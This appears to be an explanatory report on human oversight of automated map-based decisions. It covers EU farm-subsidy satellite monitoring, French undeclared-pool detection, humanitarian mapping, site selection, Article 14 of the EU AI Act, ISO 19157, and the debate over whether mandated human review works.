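The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) requires authorities to tell farmers which hectares fail a condition. The farmer can then amend the claim, withdraw part of it or send more evidence. The deadline for amendments must fall at least 15 days before the first payment. Farmers lose this option if they already know an inspector is coming, or if another kind of check found a breach that neither satellites nor photos can show.

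The Commission can be this lenient because the system covers everyone. Under the old sample checks, a farmer with a false claim usually escaped inspection, so penalties had to deter other farmers. EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023), a presentation on putting the system into practice, states that the system's general purpose is to make red lights disappear, not to track them. Estonia sends farmers a reminder if satellites show unmown grassland two weeks before the mowing deadline.

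The regulation also includes the kind of correction route that was missing in Minab. If the software finds a new building on farmland, the authorities must use this finding to update the parcel register where relevant. They may also correct a farmer's claim themselves, but they must tell the farmer and allow the farmer to disagree.

Two other rules put more of the burden on farmers. If a condition can be checked only with photos and the farmer sends none, the authorities must treat it as unmet. A farmer who misses the message or struggles with the app could lose money for a field that meets every requirement. Farmers also remain responsible for the accuracy of their applications, even where the state runs an automatic claim system.

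### The yearly quality assessment

Following up only the yellow and red parcels cannot reveal parcels wrongly marked green. If 1% of the 1,878 green parcels in Loudjani's example were wrong, follow-up would miss about 19 parcels, nearly as many as were marked yellow.

A yearly quality assessment can find such errors because it samples parcels of every colour. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026) has set the rules for it since 1 January 2026. Each member state checks a representative sample of parcels, using images from the same year that show the real situation conclusively, or field visits where necessary. It then calculates how many hectares received a wrong decision and looks for the causes.

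Where the software based its decision on a farmer's photo, the assessors may check the decision just by looking at the same photo. They would then notice if the software had mistaken clover for grass, but probably not if the photo showed only the best corner of the field.

Counting errors in hectares makes sense for a budget, but it gives small fields little weight. A hundred wrong decisions on parcels of 0.3 hectares add up to 30 hectares, the same as one wrong decision on a 30-hectare field. The rules also require a count of the parcels that still break a condition after the amendment deadline, but that is not a count of wrong decisions. A country could therefore report a small error by area even if many owners of small fields received wrong decisions.

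Member states send the results to the Commission and must propose remedies for any deficiencies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) requires the Commission to request an action plan if a serious deficiency recurs for a second year without improvement. The weakness is that each country assesses its own system and has a reason to prefer a low error figure.

The assessment has also become narrower. In 2024, 17 member states asked the Commission to revise its guideline and cut what they called a disproportionate control burden, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. Since 2026, the assessment has covered only conditions that authorities can monitor remotely. The European Commission's *Commission delivers further CAP simplification up to €215 million for farmers* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce farm visits and paperwork. However, the assessment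 no longer measures errors in the remaining conditions, where satellites cannot help and a visit would reveal the most.

Another of the 2026 rules requires authorities to record whether each change to a claim came from a satellite warning, the farmer or another source. Authorities can then count how many warnings led to a change, which could help them assess the warnings. They would need to interpret that count carefully, because some farmers may withdraw a valid claim to avoid an argument.

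### Why satellites and farmers disagree

JRC researchers examined the causes of such disagreements in *Integrating Farmer Declarations with Satellite-Derived Crops Classifications* (Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues, 2026). They compared farmers' declarations with a separate EU crop map, which software makes from satellite images with pixels 10 m wide. They did not test the Area Monitoring System, and a disagreement between a declaration and the map does not show which is wrong.

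| | Ferrara, Italy | Burgundy, France |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels in the detailed comparison | 304 | 292 |
| Pixels where map and declaration agree | 77% | 90.7% |
| Agreement on soybeans | 50.9% | 70.7% |

The paper's conclusion gives an overall accuracy of 92–94%, which neither area reached. The paper also describes the tool as covering more than 600,000 parcels, but the accuracy figures come from two small parts of the map.

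In Burgundy, the crop map differed from the farmers' declarations on 9 of 50 soybean parcels. Assouline and colleagues averaged the NDVI curves of the 41 matching parcels to show how soybeans normally develop there, then compared some of the other nine with this average. One large parcel followed the soybean curve until July and then looked like maize. The researchers consider this parcel a strong candidate for a wrong declaration or an unreported change of crop.

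Another parcel covered only 0.1 hectares and lay beside a large potato field. The map classified it as 100% potatoes, and in this case the researchers attribute the error to the satellite. A square parcel of that size is about 32 m wide, so it holds roughly nine whole pixels, and only the middle one is away from the edge. Light from the neighbouring field can affect the rest. Assouline and colleagues advise treating automatic results for parcels below 0.5 hectares as potentially unreliable.

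The potato error also shows that a common warning sign can miss mistakes. The researchers measure a parcel's purity, the share of its pixels with the most common crop, and treat a value below 60% as a sign of mixed results. The tiny parcel had a purity of 100% but was still misclassified. An agency that sent only mixed parcels to a person would have missed this error, so the agency needs a separate rule for small parcels.

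### Undeclared swimming pools in France

French owners pay more property tax if they have a permanent pool, and some never declare theirs. A 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, examined the tax authority's search for undeclared pools. The national mapping agency photographs the whole country from the air every three years, in enough detail to show objects 25 cm across. Software finds the outlines of pools and compares them with owners' declarations. A tax officer then checks every mismatch.

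More than 60% of the software's detections are false. It can mistake a farm tarpaulin or solar panels for a pool, or assign a real pool to a neighbour whose house is closer to it. Use of the software started later in France's overseas territories, partly because it first had to be trained to ignore blue roofs.

The French tax authority, the DGFiP, chose this setting deliberately. It told deputies that a stricter one would have missed taxable pools, and that officers reject false detections before anyone acts on them. It had already announced this systematic check in a 2022 press file. Early on, The Connexion's *How French tax authorities are tracking undeclared swimming pools* reported fears of unfair bills, and a deputy called the trial unconvincing in a question to the government in the Assemblée nationale.

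Whether the arrangement works depends on the officers' own error rate, which the authority does not seem to have published. Suppose the software flags 1,000 pools and 600 are false. If officers accept all 400 real ones and 5% of the false ones, they will write to 430 owners, 30 of whom (7%) will have done nothing wrong.

Such an owner can still object. A pool is taxable only if nobody could move it without demolishing it, and the photograph often cannot show this, so officers often have to exchange information with the owner before deciding. In this respect the owner is better placed than a household near a flood line that never learns why it was refused a grant.

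The trial in nine departments found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million. By June 2023, after the programme expanded to the rest of mainland France, the authority had contacted more than 120,000 owners. It is now using the same method to find undeclared buildings and update the land register, and the last group of departments was due in 2026. The 60% figure may not apply to buildings, and none of these totals shows how many pools the software missed.

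### Validators in humanitarian mapping

After a disaster, relief workers may need maps of places that commercial maps barely cover. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity, organises volunteers who trace roads and buildings from satellite images. Its software divides an area into squares. A volunteer maps a square and marks it finished, then a more experienced volunteer, the validator, accepts it or sends it back.

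AI can speed up the first step by proposing outlines. In the usual arrangement, the volunteer accepts, corrects or ignores each one, and nothing enters the shared map until a person adds it. A validator then checks the result. Either person can correct an accepted road, but a building that the software never proposed is easier to overlook.

The volunteer and the validator also tend to look at the same image, so their errors are not independent. If the image predates the flood, both may approve a bridge that no longer exists. Someone who lives nearby could correct the map directly, because anyone with an account can edit OpenStreetMap, but relief workers who had already downloaded the old version would still see the bridge on their copy.

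The share of squares that validators send back is easy to measure, but it reflects both real faults and differences in how strict validators are. A project would learn more if a second validator, with a newer image or local knowledge, rechecked a random sample of accepted squares.

### Company site searches

Companies have little reason to publish how they choose sites, and much of the public information comes from people who sell software or advice. Bosman and Foley's list of decision steps comes from consultants, and the story of the furniture company and its car park comes from the website of Esri, a software supplier. Both accounts show where people can overrule a ranking, but neither measures how often they do or whether the result is better.

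A retailer has an advantage over a city because it can compare the forecast for each new shop with the sales a year later. But the comparison covers only sites that managers approved. If the software wrongly gave a good site a low score, no shop opened there, so there are no sales figures to check the score against. To find such errors, a chain would have to open a few shops at sites the software had scored low, which is expensive.

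People who live near a rejected site usually have no formal way to object, and may not know that anyone considered the site. That may be acceptable for a furniture shop, but it would be harder to defend if the company ran the only pharmacy in the district.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a result and to stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

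A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to check every result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act has no category for maps or location decisions, so the classification depends on the purpose.

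| Use of location data | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Deciding which emergency call gets an ambulance first | High-risk |
| Safety functions in road traffic or the water supply | High-risk |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits or services | High-risk |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | High-risk |
| Pricing home insurance with a flood score | Not on the list |
| Choosing a parcel for a clinic | Not on the list |
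| Finding undeclared pools for a tax office | Probably not high-risk |
| Selecting military targets | Outside the Act |

Some uses are hard to classify under the Act. The flood-protection grants could count as an essential public benefit, although the Act's examples are closer to health care, social security and housing support. Farm subsidies fit those examples even less well. A system that only does narrow preparatory work can also fall outside the high-risk class, unless it profiles people. The clinic ranking is left out because it does not judge any one person's eligibility, even though the choice affects thousands of patients.

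The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch. Organisations can check the current date in the consolidated text of the Act.

### What ISO 19157 adds

Reviewers can use the common terms in ISO 19157, the international standard for geographic data quality, to judge a map, since Article 14 does not define what makes one good. The standard's main groups of terms fit the clinic analysis well.

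| Quality group | Example in the clinic analysis |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Are all 11 existing clinics present, with no extra ones? |
| Logical consistency | Do any parcel outlines cross themselves? |
| Positional accuracy | How far is each bus stop from its true position? |
| Thematic accuracy | Is a parcel marked "vacant" really vacant? |
| Temporal quality | Are the dates right, and is the record still valid? |

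An organisation can use these groups to state what it measured, how, and with what result. "The map is 95% accurate" could mean that 95% of the clinics are present or that 95% of the parcels have the right land use, and a parcel could be correct on one measure and wrong on the other. The standard sets no pass mark, so a city has to decide whether an error of 20 m is acceptable.

The European Commission's *LPIS Quality Assurance Framework* (2019) sets out quality measures for the register of farm parcels used for EU farm payments. It follows three older ISO standards that ISO 19157 combined and replaced. Data that pass every measure can still be used in an analysis that answers the wrong question, so ISO 19157 covers only part of a review.

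### Controls that nobody has tested in use

The Area Monitoring System has operated for years, but GIS agents built on language models are much newer. Subramanian and Jain's September 2026 review draws on 52 sources to examine the risks of such agents and how to control them. They found no field tests, in systems already in use, of two controls that many people propose. One requires the model to call a GIS tool for every spatial claim, so that it computes a distance instead of just writing one. The other requires the model to refuse to answer if it lacks the data.

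They also list ten risks with a control for each, and label eight of the controls as untested candidates. The eight include age limits for data and a procedure for people to contest a result and have it escalated. Only two controls rest on established practice in geography: repeating an analysis with different zones, and mapping errors by area instead of reporting one overall figure.

This was a narrative review in English of work up to January 2026, so it could have missed a trial, and a lack of evidence does not mean that the controls fail. One control had encouraging laboratory results in the ESFlow experiment, where restricting an agent to tested tools greatly reduced silent errors. But researchers wrote the requests in that experiment, and a busy official may ask vaguer questions or find a way around a system that keeps refusing. There is also no published evidence on how well the changes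 to Maven after the Minab strike work.

### The dispute over required oversight

Some researchers think that requiring human oversight can do harm. The reviewer has little time, sees mostly what the software shows, and needs a good reason to disagree with it. If the result is wrong, the reviewer's signature is on it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver.

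In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, so the policies make faulty software look acceptable. Several cases support his argument. Reviewers of emissions figures caught only 31% of the errors that violated a written definition, and US military reviewers repeatedly confirmed the school in Minab as a target.

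Defenders of oversight reply that these reviewers lacked what they needed. By contrast, the French tax officers reject more than half of what the software sends them, and the staff in Wisconsin who checked satellite detections of manure removed most of the false ones. In both programmes, people had their own evidence and could reject a detection without asking permission.

Both cases also favoured human review, because false detections were common and reviewers expected them. If 99 of 100 green lights are right, an official who checks them all will get used to approving. The students who looked for rare cancer cells missed about half of them. Evidence from the pool programme therefore cannot show that people would catch rare errors in a system that is usually right. A careful check of a random sample is a more promising way to catch rare errors than a quick look at everything.

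Time for review is easier to provide than it may seem. If the 60% figure held throughout the French programme, officers had to examine about 300,000 detections to find 120,000 owners. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 16 people. But France has been losing staff with local knowledge. The number of full-time posts for land-register surveyors, who took on some of the checking, fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025. This decline began before the software was introduced.

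The two sides are closest on measurement. Green would keep people in decisions, but he wants agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they adopt a system. Article 14 does not go this far, since it requires that people can intervene but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The farm payment rules come closer because they require countries to count the hectares with wrong decisions, but they do not separate the software's errors from the staff's.

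Measurement has drawbacks, as the complaint by 17 member states shows. It also requires records, and Subramanian and Jain warn that a log of location searches can reveal where people live and travel. A city could keep the full record of its clinic review because that record concerns parcels, but it would have to limit who can read the log of residents' address searches and delete that log sooner.
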